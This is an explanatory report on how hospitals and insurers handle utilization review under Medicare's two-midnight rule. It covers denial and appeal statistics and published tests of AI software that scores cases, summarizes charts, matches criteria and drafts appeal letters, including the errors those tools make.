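# Dividing the Work Between AI and Clinicians in Hospital Utilization Management

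## What hospital utilization management is and who does it

In utilization management, a hospital checks that care is medically necessary, that staff have classified it correctly, and that an insurer is likely to pay for it. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, requires participating hospitals in the United States to do this. Hospitals also do it because private insurers refuse a sizeable share of their claims on first submission. The treating physician writes the orders. A utilization review nurse compares the chart with admission criteria and sends clinical information to the insurer. A physician advisor, whom the hospital employs or contracts, judges disputed cases, advises the treating physician, and makes the hospital's case to the insurer's doctors.

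Hospitals now use AI software for parts of this work. It reads charts, scores cases and drafts letters, while nurses and physicians still make the contested decisions. Insurers have bought similar software for their side of the same disputes. In the Stanford policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) call this an arms race and add that concrete evidence of how much anyone uses the tools, or how well they work, "remains scarce".

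Many of the disputes are over whether a patient in a hospital bed is an inpatient or an outpatient. The outpatients are mostly there for observation, which means the hospital continues to test and treat them while a physician decides whether they need admission. Observation usually lasts less than 24 hours and should very rarely exceed 48, according to the Medicare guidance that Oke, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) cite in *Quality improvement project to reduce medicare 1-day write-offs*. They also note that six of the ten most common reasons for a short inpatient stay were among the ten most common reasons for observation. Two patients with the same complaint can therefore have different statuses, and the hospital's payment differs a good deal between the two statuses.

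### From the emergency department to the admission order

Suppose a 78-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with chest pain on a Saturday afternoon. She has traditional Medicare, in which the government is the insurer. She is an outpatient until a physician orders her admission. Medicare's guide for patients, *Inpatient or outpatient hospital status affects your costs*, explains that this is true even if she spends the night.

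Her treating physician has to choose a status under the two-midnight rule. According to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, inpatient payment is generally appropriate when the admitting physician expects the patient to need medically necessary hospital care that crosses two midnights, and the medical record supports that expectation. Because payment depends on the expectation rather than the actual length of stay, it stands even if the patient recovers unexpectedly fast, dies, transfers to another hospital, or leaves against medical advice. *Understanding the Finer Points of the Two-Midnight Rule*, a column in the Medicare audit trade publication RACmonitor, reports that neither the regulation nor the manual specifies how confident the physician must be, and settles on 51 percent as defensible.

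The midnight count starts when the patient begins to receive hospital care, including care in the emergency department or at another hospital, not when the physician writes the order. Time in the waiting room does not count. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, gives an example that fits the woman's case. Her physician wants a stress test, but the hospital offers none on Sundays, so she will still be there on Monday, two midnights after she arrived. Because the second midnight is due to a scheduling delay and not necessary care, only the first counts, and she goes into observation.

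On Sunday morning a repeat blood test shows damage to the heart muscle. The physician now expects her to need treatment through at least Sunday night and writes an inpatient order. Saturday's midnight counts toward the two midnights, although she was an outpatient then.

Some shorter stays also qualify. CMS makes exceptions for newly started mechanical ventilation and for procedures on its inpatient-only list, which it is now phasing out. Since 2016 it has also allowed inpatient payment case by case when the admitting physician judges a shorter admission necessary and the medical record supports that judgment. Those cases are subject to medical review, and CMS prioritizes reviewing admissions for minor procedures that last only a few hours.

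CMS adopted the two-midnight rule, for admissions from October 2013, partly to stop the long observation stays that audits had encouraged. Medicare's recovery auditors had found many short inpatient stays that they thought belonged in outpatient care, and took back the payments. Hospitals protected themselves by keeping patients in observation for longer. RACmonitor's *How Patient Rights are Being Impacted by Medicare Advantage Plans* describes patients who still needed hospital care but never met the auditors' inpatient criteria.

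### The hospital reviews its own case

The utilization review nurse reviews the chart next. At Stanford Health Care, Oke and colleagues write, nurses review each patient's status within 24 hours of hospitalization and again before discharge, and a physician advisor is available for the more complex cases. Doylestown Health, a 270-bed hospital near Philadelphia, had a cruder routine before it bought utilization review software. Its nurses started each day at one end of the patient roster and worked through it one chart at a time, as Mace (2022) reports in *Using Technology to Improve Observation Rates and Drive Appropriate Admissions*. A patient who seemed right for observation in the morning was not reviewed again until the next day. Review nurses also tend to work Monday to Friday, so a case that changes on a Sunday, as the woman's did, may wait.

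The nurse makes a first judgment using screening criteria. These are published checklists, chiefly InterQual and MCG, of the findings and treatments that support a given level of care for each condition. For chest pain, the nurse might look for abnormal cardiac blood tests, changes on the electrocardiogram or intravenous drugs. A case that meets the criteria usually goes no further, and one that fails can go to the physician advisor, who can consider factors the checklist omits. For Medicare patients, the two-midnight benchmark takes precedence over both products, so a patient can fail InterQual and still qualify as an inpatient. Mary Beth Mitchell, who headed case management at Doylestown, told Mace that working through criteria can turn a nurse into a box-checker.

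If the reviewers think the woman belongs in observation, they recommend a change, and the treating physician decides. The hospital has to complete the change before she leaves and meet other conditions. If staff notice the problem only after discharge, the hospital loses most of the money. In such cases, Stanford bills Medicare for some ancillary services but not for an inpatient stay, and writes off the rest. These write-offs came to $10.8 million in fiscal year 2016, $3.4 million in 2017 and $2.6 million in 2018, though these figures are list charges, which are well above what Medicare would have paid.

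Stanford then tested a prompt in the electronic record that used a fixed rule and no AI. It appeared when a physician ordered the discharge of a traditional Medicare patient who had been an inpatient for fewer than two midnights, so that the physician and nurse would recheck the patient's status. Oke and colleagues randomized 88 patients over three months in 2019. With the prompt on, 8 of 48 patients left as inpatients, compared with 23 of 40 when it was silent. The trial was small, and the researchers had to estimate how many of the 23 really met inpatient criteria (about 6). Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that many of these errors happened because nobody checked the patient's status in time, rather than because the clinical judgment was hard.

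### The insurer reviews the same case

While the woman has traditional Medicare, no insurer's reviewer follows her stay day by day. After the hospital bills Medicare, a Medicare Administrative Contractor (a company that handles claims for CMS) may review her case as part of a sample of short stays. These contractors took over the reviews from Medicare's quality improvement organizations in September 2025.

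If she has a Medicare Advantage plan instead, a second review begins while she is still in the hospital. Private insurers run these plans, which now enroll more than half of all Medicare beneficiaries. Almost every enrollee needs prior authorization, the insurer's approval in advance, for some services, and inpatient stays are among the most common, according to the health policy research group KFF in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Because an emergency cannot wait for approval, the hospital admits her first. The review nurse then sends the insurer a summary of her chart, and the insurer's reviewer agrees or disagrees with her status. This review during the stay is called concurrent review.

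The insurer may refuse to pay for the stay, or pay only for observation. The hospital can then ask for a peer-to-peer call, in which its physician advisor or the treating physician tries to persuade a physician at the insurer to reverse the denial. If the call fails, or if the denial arrives after the hospital has sent its bill, the hospital can appeal in writing with evidence from the chart. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its refusal of an authorization, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). Payment disputes also depend on the contract between hospital and insurer, and these contracts vary widely on appeal deadlines and on what counts as medically necessary (Weinreb and Landon, *Variation in medical claim denials*, 2026).

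Hospitals and insurers also disagree about which criteria apply. Since the 2024 plan year, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage plans from using authorization requirements that make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare. In September 2025, the professional societies of hospitalists (SHM) and physician advisors (ACPA) complained to CMS about a new Aetna policy that tied the handling of inpatient claims to MCG criteria. Aetna said the policy would reduce paperwork. In their letter, *Aetna Medicare Advantage Level of Severity Inpatient Admission Policy* (2025), the societies objected that it "effectively redefines inpatient and observation".

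Observation accounted for 14.4% to 16.1% of Medicare Advantage claims in the first half of 2024, according to vendor data published by the hospitals' trade association (AHA, 2024). In traditional Medicare, the share fell from 5.2% to 3.7% over the year to mid-2024. *Report to the Congress* (2026), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, records a similar complaint from hospital representatives that private plans deny or downgrade claims more often. Both accounts come from the hospital side, which loses money when claims are downgraded, and differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the gap.

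Hospitals and insurers both review the patient's chart, often with the same checklists, but for different purposes. The hospital's nurse checks a claim that the hospital is about to make, and a mistake costs the hospital money or exposes it to an audit. Mistakes by the insurer's reviewer, who decides whether to pay someone else's claim, can leave the hospital unpaid or the patient without care. Public argument about AI mostly concerns insurers. Class actions accuse national insurers of using algorithms to deny claims wrongfully. In a 2024 survey by state insurance regulators, cited by Mello and colleagues, 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. Hospital software mostly gathers documentation and fills in forms to win approval, so evidence that an insurer's algorithm refuses too much care doesn't apply to it.

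### What each status costs

Medicare pays the hospital for an inpatient stay under Part A, its hospital insurance, at a rate set in advance from the patient's diagnoses, procedures and severity of illness. Observation falls under Part B, which covers outpatient care and physicians' services. Since 2016 Medicare has made one comprehensive payment for observation instead of paying for each service separately. Oke and colleagues quote average payments of $5,142 for a short inpatient stay and $1,741 for an observation stay. Those amounts are old, but a threefold gap explains why hospitals and insurers dispute whether a one-night stay should be billed as inpatient or observation.

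The patient's bill is less predictable. An inpatient pays one deductible for the first 60 days, $1,736 in 2026 and $1,776 in 2027, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026). An outpatient pays the Part B deductible, $283 in 2026, and then up to 20% of the approved cost. Oke and colleagues say that patients often owe more under Part B. That looks doubtful for a short stay in 2026, because at a flat 20% the approved hospital charges would have to reach about $7,500 before the outpatient bill exceeded the inpatient deductible. Part B also does not cover the drugs a patient routinely takes at home, so a patient under observation has to claim them from her drug plan. She may pay more if the hospital's pharmacy is outside that plan's network, according to Medicare Interactive's *Outpatient Hospital Services*.

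The largest cost for the woman with chest pain can come after she leaves the hospital. Traditional Medicare covers a skilled nursing facility, which provides the short-term care that often follows a hospital stay, only after three days as an inpatient. Observation days and the day of discharge do not count. This count differs from the one used for the two-midnight rule. She arrived on Saturday and became an inpatient on Sunday. If she goes home on Tuesday, she has spent three nights in the hospital but has only two inpatient days, and she may have to pay the whole nursing-facility bill herself. If she stays until Wednesday, she qualifies for coverage and pays $217 a day from day 21 to day 100 in the nursing facility, at 2026 rates.

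Such a strict cutoff might keep some people in the hospital longer than they need. In a February 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Chen and colleagues studied the effects of Medicare's return to the three-day requirement after a suspension. AJMC quotes their conclusion that it appeared to prolong hospital stays without improving outcomes.

Medicare Advantage plans may waive the three-day requirement, but they can still deny coverage for a nursing facility by refusing prior authorization. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that federal inspectors examined requests to 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024 and found that the organizations denied 12% of those for skilled nursing facilities, with rates for individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization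 Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that the denial rate for post-acute care is substantially higher than the rate for all requests.

### How often insurers refuse, and how often they give way

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, or 1.7 per enrollee, according to KFF's count from the insurers' filings with CMS. Traditional Medicare, which requires authorization for only a few services, made about 2 per 100 beneficiaries. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The filings do not separate hospital stays from other services.

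KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied an average of 12% of standard requests in 2025, and that 67% of appeals against those denials succeeded. This denial rate is higher than the 2024 figure, but the comparison does not establish a rise because the two were calculated differently. The 2025 average weights each insurer by its enrollment, while the 2024 figure pools all requests. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, receives few requests per enrollee and denies an unusually high share of them, so weighting by enrollment raises the average.

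Prior authorization figures don't cover what happens to the hospital's bill. Weinreb and Landon followed inpatient claims from more than 150 health plans through 2019 and weighted each claim by what Medicare would have paid.

| Insurer | Initially denied | Share of denials later paid | Finally denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| Commercial | 14.9% | 72.8% | 4.1% |
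| Medicaid | 14.4% | 65.1% | 5.0% |

Hospitals with the largest share of low-income patients had a higher initial denial rate (18.3%) than other hospitals (14.7%). The data are seven years old and give no reasons for denial, so denials for a missing form are counted together with denials over medical necessity. Any resubmission also counts as an appeal. A June 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Vabson, Hicks and Chernew, summarized in Becker's Payer Issues' *What 8 recent studies found about Medicare Advantage*, found similar numbers for Medicare Advantage claims in general. Insurers initially denied 17% of claims and eventually reversed 57% of those denials.

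Overturn rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. The term usually means the share of *contested* denials that the insurer or an appeal body reverses, and KFF calculates its 80.7% figure this way. Weinreb and Landon call that share the win rate and use "overturn rate" for the share of all initial denials that end in payment.

A high overturn rate also doesn't mean that most denials were wrong. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, and some denials are reversed only because the hospital finally sent a missing document. Federal inspectors made a more direct estimate by re-examining a sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage organizations issued in one week of 2019. According to *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026*, 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payment requests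 met both the coverage rules and the plan's billing rules. Both figures are far below 80%, but they still represent many patients and a lot of money.

Weinreb and Landon cite research that put the cost of appealing denials at roughly half the revenue in dispute. Hospitals therefore have reason to make appeals cheaper and to keep charts that give insurers fewer grounds for denial.

### Predictive scores and large language models

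A predictive score is a model's estimate, from chart data, of an outcome such as justified inpatient status or a denial. Developers fit the model to past cases, using the vital signs, test results, drugs and diagnoses in each chart and the way the case ended. A new patient's score can change as data is added to the chart. At Doylestown, XSOLIS software rescanned charts continually and alerted the review nurses when a patient's condition suggested a change of status, so they would see on Monday morning that a blood test had been abnormal on Sunday. The score's meaning depends on the outcome the developers chose. A model fitted to insurers' past denials estimates how an insurer will behave, which may have little to do with whether the patient needed inpatient care.

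A large language model reads and writes text. Staff can give it the physicians' notes and ask which passages are relevant to each checklist item, or have it summarize a week's stay for the insurer or draft an appeal letter. Mello and colleagues list similar uses for hospitals, including explaining medical necessity, linking supporting documents and checking a submission for gaps. The output is prose, which is quick to use but slow to check because a model can write a fluent sentence that nothing in the chart supports. When Mello and colleagues assessed such tools at Stanford Health Care, they found that some of the administrative staff who prepare coverage requests had very little understanding of how the software works or where it goes wrong.

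## What the software prepares, and how accurate it is

Before a nurse or physician decides anything, utilization management software scores the case, summarizes the chart, matches the chart to admission criteria, and drafts the appeal letter or the briefing for a peer-to-peer call. One vendor may sell all four functions together, but they fail in different ways, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

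### Scoring a case

Xsolis's Care Level Score estimates whether a patient belongs in inpatient care. Its inputs include medical history, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and orders, according to Xsolis's *Peer-Reviewed Proof Your Teams Can Trust*. A cutoff turns the numerical score into a recommendation.

A denial score works the same way but estimates a different outcome. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*. Their data set had 99,079 claims, 27.4% of which were rejected or only partly paid, and they fitted a gradient-boosted model to four fifths of the claims. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Calibration then adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 70% of the claims with a score of 70% are denied. Along with the probability, the user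 sees which features of the claim raised or lowered it and which combinations of diagnosis, procedure and drug codes often lead to denial. The software also estimates how much the probability would fall if, for example, the hospital had obtained prior authorization.

On the remaining claims, the model caught 76% of the denials, and 80% of the claims it flagged were denied. So among 19,816 claims, it missed roughly 1,300 denials and raised 1,000 false alarms. That is accurate enough to choose which claims to review first, but not to decide which claims can go unreviewed. The claims were synthetic, so the accuracy partly reflects the regularity of the generated data, and real insurers are probably less consistent.

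*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real notes from NYU Langone Health in New York to test whether language models could predict insurance denials and four clinical outcomes. The models were scored by AUROC, which for denials is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen denied case above a randomly chosen paid one. Random guessing would score 50%. Without extra training, general models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on denials and three of the other outcomes. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on the hospital's notes and internet text. It scored 43% on denials at first and 87% after further training on past denials.

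The general models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. A newer model would probably get more information from the notes, but it still would not have the record of how each insurer has treated this hospital's claims. The jump from 43% to 87% suggests that this record matters a lot.

### What a model learns from past denials

That record has several weaknesses as training data, one of which is delay. Seneviratne (2026) points out in *Why utilization management is one of healthcare AI's hardest problems* that approvals, denials, appeals and reversals arrive weeks or months after the stay. Seneviratne is an executive at R1, which sells utilization management software, and the article is sponsored, but a vendor has little reason to invent this complaint. Before those outcomes arrive, an insurer may change its policy, as Aetna did when it tied the handling of inpatient claims to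 MCG criteria. A model trained on decisions from before the change then scores new patients by the old rules.

The outcome data are also incomplete. Patients and providers contest only a small share of denials, and the rest enter the training data as denials even though an appeal might have reversed some of them. The contested cases are probably too strong to represent the rest. Developers must also choose whether to predict initial or final denials. Insurers later pay many of the claims they first refuse, so the two choices would produce quite different scores for the same patient.

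Seneviratne notes that requirements also differ by insurer, plan, contract and local market, and that insurers' behavior departs from their written policies. A single model trained on all insurers' cases learns an average that may fit none of them, but the smaller insurers have too few cases to train separate models.

Even with perfect data, a denial score would still predict the insurer's behavior, which can differ greatly from medical need, as Jiang and colleagues' results show. When they tested their denial-trained model on clinical outcomes, it scored 50% on readmission within 30 days, 52% on length of stay and 51% on the patient's burden of chronic disease, all no better than chance, and 30% on death in the hospital, which is worse than chance. These low scores may partly be an artifact, since a small model trained to predict one outcome can do badly on another. But a model trained on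 readmissions scored 84% on deaths and only 57% on denials, and training on all five outcomes together raised the result on denials by only one point, to 88%.

So a low chance of payment is a reason to expect a dispute, but it is weak evidence about whether the patient needed to be an inpatient. If an insurer routinely refuses one-night stays for chest pain, a denial score will rate the woman's claim as likely to be denied however sick she is. A hospital that uses such a score to decide her status is basing its admissions on the insurer's payment habits.

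Using the same score to set the order of work is much safer. Pennic (2026) reports in *R1 Unveils Phare Utilization Management on Phare OS* that R1's Phare product ranks cases by risk of audit or denial, using insurers' contract terms, local policies and past denials. Phare also projects how a stay would fare if the hospital billed it as inpatient care. In an early assessment for one customer, about 65% of observation cases met R1's threshold for inpatient billing. This figure is a projection from R1's database of past insurer decisions and does not mean that 65% of those patients had the wrong status under the two-midnight rule.

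Developers can avoid relying on the insurer by training on the status the hospital finally billed. However, the physician advisors' society ACPA (2025) describes the care patients receive under the two statuses as "often indistinguishable". A model trained on billed status therefore learns the hospital's own habits, along with any mistakes nobody caught before discharge.

### Tests on inpatient status itself

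Lindor and colleagues (2020) followed 2,257 patients aged 65 and over who were admitted from one emergency department over 90 days, and found that physicians had chosen the wrong status for 36% of them. Software could therefore be wrong fairly often and still be useful as a second opinion.

The most direct test of software comes from Baylor Scott & White Health, a hospital system in Texas, where Watson, Light and Shaver studied the Xsolis score. They published the results in Baylor's own journal in 2025. *Peer-Reviewed Evidence that AI is Reshaping Concurrent Authorization*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 86% of the patients whose score indicated inpatient care were inpatients at discharge. Xsolis' own account, *Peer-Reviewed Studies Across Major U.S. Health Systems Validate AI in Utilization Management* (2026), adds that the score predicted status better than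 traditional commercial screening tools.

The 86% covers only the patients whom the score marked as inpatients, so it isn't the score's overall accuracy and doesn't measure how many inpatients the score missed. It also depends heavily on the mix of patients. At Yale New Haven Health, which uses the same score, about 17% of patients left under observation before the software arrived, so calling every patient an inpatient would have been right about 83% of the time. Baylor's mix may be very different, and without knowing it one can't tell whether 86% is a large improvement or hardly any. The figure is also harder to interpret if Baylor's reviewers could see the score while they decided each patient's status, because the score would then have helped produce the outcome it predicted.

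The same problem appears in a study of a related question, whether to admit an emergency patient at all. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* gave a general language model three levels of clinical information about 221 patients. The model's accuracy rose from 72.4% with the least information to 76.5% with the most. But with the most information, it recommended admission for 38 of the 48 patients who belonged in the discharge group, compared with 21 with the least. Admitting every patient would have been more accurate than the model, at 78%.

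A model fitted to past cases did better on a similar question at Mount Sinai in New York. Its developers used 1.8 million earlier emergency visits and tested it on 46,912 new ones in 2024. It predicted admission with 85.4% accuracy, against 81.6% for the triage nurses, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Neither study concerns payment status. I expect status to be harder to predict, because patients who go home are usually less sick than those who stay, whereas an observation patient and an inpatient may be in adjacent beds with the same illness.

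### Summarizing the chart

To prepare a summary, the software uses the chart's free text as well as its numbers. *Xsolis Launches GenAI Peer-to-Peer Synopsis to Arm Hospital Physician Advisors* (Pennic, 2026) describes Xsolis's briefing for peer-to-peer calls, which draws on laboratory values, vital signs, drug orders, nursing notes and progress notes. A large language model turns these into a day-by-day account of how sick the patient was and what the staff did about it.

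Many systems search the record first and give the model only the passages that look relevant. Campos and colleagues applied this method to insurers' policies. Their software cuts each document into pieces of about 1,200 characters, searches them for exact words and similar meaning, and passes the five best matches to the model. If an important fact lies outside those five pieces, the output will omit it without any sign to the reader.

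The most worrying errors are therefore omissions and facts from the wrong day, such as a low blood pressure from Saturday that the summary presents as current on Monday. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that when researchers had a GPT-4-based system rewrite clinical guidelines in clearer language, they found omissions or changes of meaning in up to 20% of the rewritten subsections. That figure is only a rough guide to errors in chart summaries, because guidelines differ from charts and GPT-4 is several generations old.

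A program can catch some errors. Campos and colleagues compared the numbers in each finished report with the data behind it and could trace 98% of them. This check would catch an invented potassium level, but not a missing one or a real one with the wrong date.

A summary's purpose also affects what it contains. Xsolis designed its briefing to highlight findings that favor inpatient status and to explain why a lower level of care would have been unsafe. That suits a physician advisor who is about to argue with the insurer's doctor. An advisor who is still deciding whether to argue the case also needs the evidence against inpatient status, such as a normal scan or a note that the patient walked the corridor without pain.

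### Matching the chart to criteria

For criteria matching, the software has to find the relevant information in the chart, compare it with the checklist's thresholds, and combine the answers correctly. In a fainting checklist from EvidenceCare, a company that sells admission software, severe dehydration counts if the patient has any one of several findings, such as a 5% loss of body weight, while persistent dehydration counts only if fluids by mouth and fluids by vein have both failed. A program that mixes up these rules can reach the wrong answer even if it reads the chart accurately.

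The software produces a list of criteria, each marked as met or unmet, ideally with the passage that supports it. EvidenceCare's *Automating Admission Criteria* describes the company's own product, which shows physicians the admission criteria inside the electronic record so they can choose a status while writing the order.

Such matching can be very accurate on real notes when the criteria are clear. Duke University's health innovation institute built a tool that checks surgical notes against ten criteria for prior authorization, and DIHI (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy on 40 complex notes. Accuracy was 99.8% on 100 planned operations, which five orthopedic surgeons checked. These percentages must refer to individual criteria, since 98.5% of 40 notes is not a whole number. The tool therefore made six errors in 400 judgments on the complex notes. If each error fell in a different note, 6 of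 the 40 notes (15%) contained a mistake, and one mistake can be enough to get a request denied.

### When the chart does not contain the answer

A checklist item can be met, unmet or impossible to judge because nobody wrote the information down. Seo and colleagues built a test around this last possibility, using South Korea's national insurance rules for drugs against cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. For each of 74 drug regimens, they wrote three patient cases. One met every condition, one clearly violated a condition, and one omitted a fact the rules required. For example, the rules cover topotecan as a second treatment for recurrent cervical cancer. A patient with recurrent cancer who has had no earlier treatment is ineligible. If the case omits whether she has had any, the right answer is "undeterminable".

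Six models received the official guideline, the patient's details, and a prompt that defined the three possible answers of eligible, ineligible, and undeterminable. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models correctly identified 93.2% to 98.6% of the eligible cases and 86.5% to 97.3% of the ineligible cases, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of the undeterminable cases. They misclassified nearly all the remaining undeterminable cases as eligible.

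| Answers on the 74 undeterminable cases | Undeterminable (correct) | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 37 | 4 |

Of the 235 wrong answers across all the models, 196 were definite verdicts on cases with a missing fact. The layout of the rules contributed to these errors, as the models often missed conditions that appeared only in a subheading or a footnote, such as a requirement that the hospital have certain specialists. For uterine cancer, which had the most complicated rules, with up to 11 conditions for one regimen, the models recognized only 16.7% of the undeterminable cases but got 99% or more of the clear ones right.

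This is a problem for a common way of dividing the work, in which the software clears the easy cases and passes the ambiguous ones to a nurse, because the software has to recognize which cases are ambiguous. In the Korean test, between 30% and 55% of the cases that needed a person would never have reached one, and the software would have approved most of those. For GPT-5.4, roughly a third of all "eligible" answers were for cases with missing information. That share would be lower in a hospital where fewer charts had gaps, but the nurse still couldn't tell those answers from the sound ones.

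Instructing the models to check every condition step by step brought no significant improvement, and neither did giving them web search, which they hardly used. Converting the guideline from PDF to plain text made all six models less accurate, by more than 10 percentage points for the two Claude models. Repeating the question is unlikely to expose the gaps, because when each model answered every case three times, the three answers all differed in only one of 1,332 combinations of model and case.

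A hospital can instead check for missing information separately from the verdict. The model would supply a passage from the chart for each required item, and a fixed rule would send any case with an empty item to a nurse, regardless of the model's verdict. Seo and colleagues suggest combining language models with rule engines in roughly this way, though they did not test it. The model could still attach an irrelevant passage to an item, but a nurse can spot one much faster than a missing fact.

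For two reasons, the test may make the models look worse than they are. It treats any missing fact as decisive, whereas a clinician might reasonably assume that a patient had no earlier treatment if the chart mentions none. Also, nobody gave human reviewers the same cases under the same conditions, so nurses may fill in missing facts too.

### Drafting letters and call briefings

A drafting tool takes the case summary, the service or stay in dispute and, for an appeal, the insurer's reason for refusing. It writes an argument, which a person edits and sends. Awan and Raza (2026) tested the quality of first drafts in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*. They wrote 45 synthetic cases in five specialties and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a letter for every case, 135 in all. The prompt contained the diagnosis, its code, the treatment and the patient's history,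 but not the insurer's criteria.

The letters' clinical content was strong, with the models averaging between 11.69 and 11.98 on a 12-point scale for accuracy, argument and structure. The models differed most in whether their letters addressed the insurer's likely objection. In the 16 cases where the insurer would want proof that the patient had tried other treatments first, GPT-4o fully addressed this requirement in 8, Claude in 15 and Gemini in 14.

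Then Awan and Raza looked for the details that an insurer's office needs to process a request.

| Detail present, out of 45 letters | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code for the service | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Place of service | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Length of authorization requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Offer of a peer-to-peer call | 42 | 28 | 44 |

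Two thirds of the letters had no billing code, and more than 90% did not say how long the authorization should last. A physician checking only the clinical content would miss these omissions. They are fairly simple to fix because hospitals already store most of these details in their billing and scheduling systems. Awan and Raza recommend that software insert the details from those systems and that the model write only the clinical argument.

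The high clinical scores deserve some caution. An automated system did the first scoring, and a manual check then led to 62 corrections, all upward. Nobody searched systematically for scores that were too high. The researchers found no invented clinical facts, but they compared only five letters with the case data in detail.

*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 letters written by ChatGPT-5, in which the errors were easier to find. Two reviewers read each letter and rated the reasoning as strong in 26. One letter cited a trial of an unrelated anemia drug to support a phosphate-binding drug. Six letters had wrong diagnosis codes, most often because the model labeled kidney disease as stage 3b when the patient's test result placed it in stage 3a.

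Awan and Raza's letters had almost no coding errors of this kind, probably because their prompt supplied the diagnosis code, whereas Aiumtrakul and colleagues told the model to choose one. Copying a code is much easier than choosing one, so a hospital that already has the right code in its records should not ask a language model to produce it.

### From drug approvals to hospital stays

Most of this detailed testing concerns drugs, and much of it uses invented patients. Drug criteria mainly depend on facts that are settled when the request goes in, such as the stage of a cancer or the treatments a patient has already had. Inpatient status under the two-midnight rule depends on what a physician expects to happen next, and the evidence changes from hour to hour. Seneviratne notes that a case that looks borderline at admission can be well supported 48 hours later. Software that is highly accurate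 on drug criteria therefore may not be as accurate on inpatient status.

Invented patients' records are also tidier than real ones. The Korean test supplied each patient's details as a structured list, and Seo and colleagues warn that the software could do worse with real charts, where it must first find the facts. Awan and Raza expect software to invent more facts when records are incomplete. Duke's results show that software can be accurate with real notes, at least when the criteria are few and clear.

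A hospital appealing a denied stay usually has the insurer's objection in writing, so the software rarely has to predict it, as Awan and Raza's models did. An appeal letter for a finished stay doesn't need a future authorization period, but it does need the right dates, claim number and contract terms, which a draft can omit just as easily.

All the models in these tests now have successors, which will probably miss fewer footnotes and choose better codes. It would take a separate test to show whether they are also better at withholding a verdict. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were little better at this than smaller ones, so general progress may not be enough.

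The weakness matters for hospital stays because charts are often incomplete at the first review. On Sunday morning, the chart of the woman with chest pain may contain an abnormal blood test but no plan for that night. If the software marks her as meeting inpatient criteria, the nurse has little reason to ask the physician for the missing plan, and the insurer's reviewer may be the first to notice the gap.

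## Who prepares, who decides and who answers for the decision

When software wrongly marks a case as meeting inpatient criteria, someone has to be responsible for catching the mistake. Federal rules partly settle who that is by reserving certain findings for physicians, but they leave the work of preparing cases, where hospitals use AI, almost entirely to each hospital.

### The utilization review committee

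Under 42 CFR 482.30 (published on FindLaw), a hospital that treats Medicare or Medicaid patients must have a utilization review plan and a committee to carry it out. At least two of the committee's members must be doctors of medicine or osteopathy. A hospital normally forms the committee from its own staff, but one too small to do so can use an outside group, such as one set up by the local medical society and hospitals. Nobody may review a case if they have a direct financial interest in the hospital, such as part ownership, or took part in the patient's care. The regulation doesn't apply where a quality improvement organization, a contractor that reviews care for Medicare, has taken over binding review for the hospital.

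ICD10monitor's *Strategies for Creating a Valuable Utilization Review Committee* suggests adding people from nursing, finance and appeals to the committee, and reports that government surveyors typically expect it to meet at least once a quarter. A committee that meets quarterly can't decide whether a patient should be an inpatient tonight, so in practice individual physician members have to decide case by case.

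Before anyone finds that an admission or a continued stay is unnecessary, the committee must consult the treating physician and give them a chance to present their views. If the treating physician agrees or offers no view, one committee member can make the finding. If the treating physician disagrees, at least two members must make it. The hospital, the patient and the treating physician must then receive written notice within two days.

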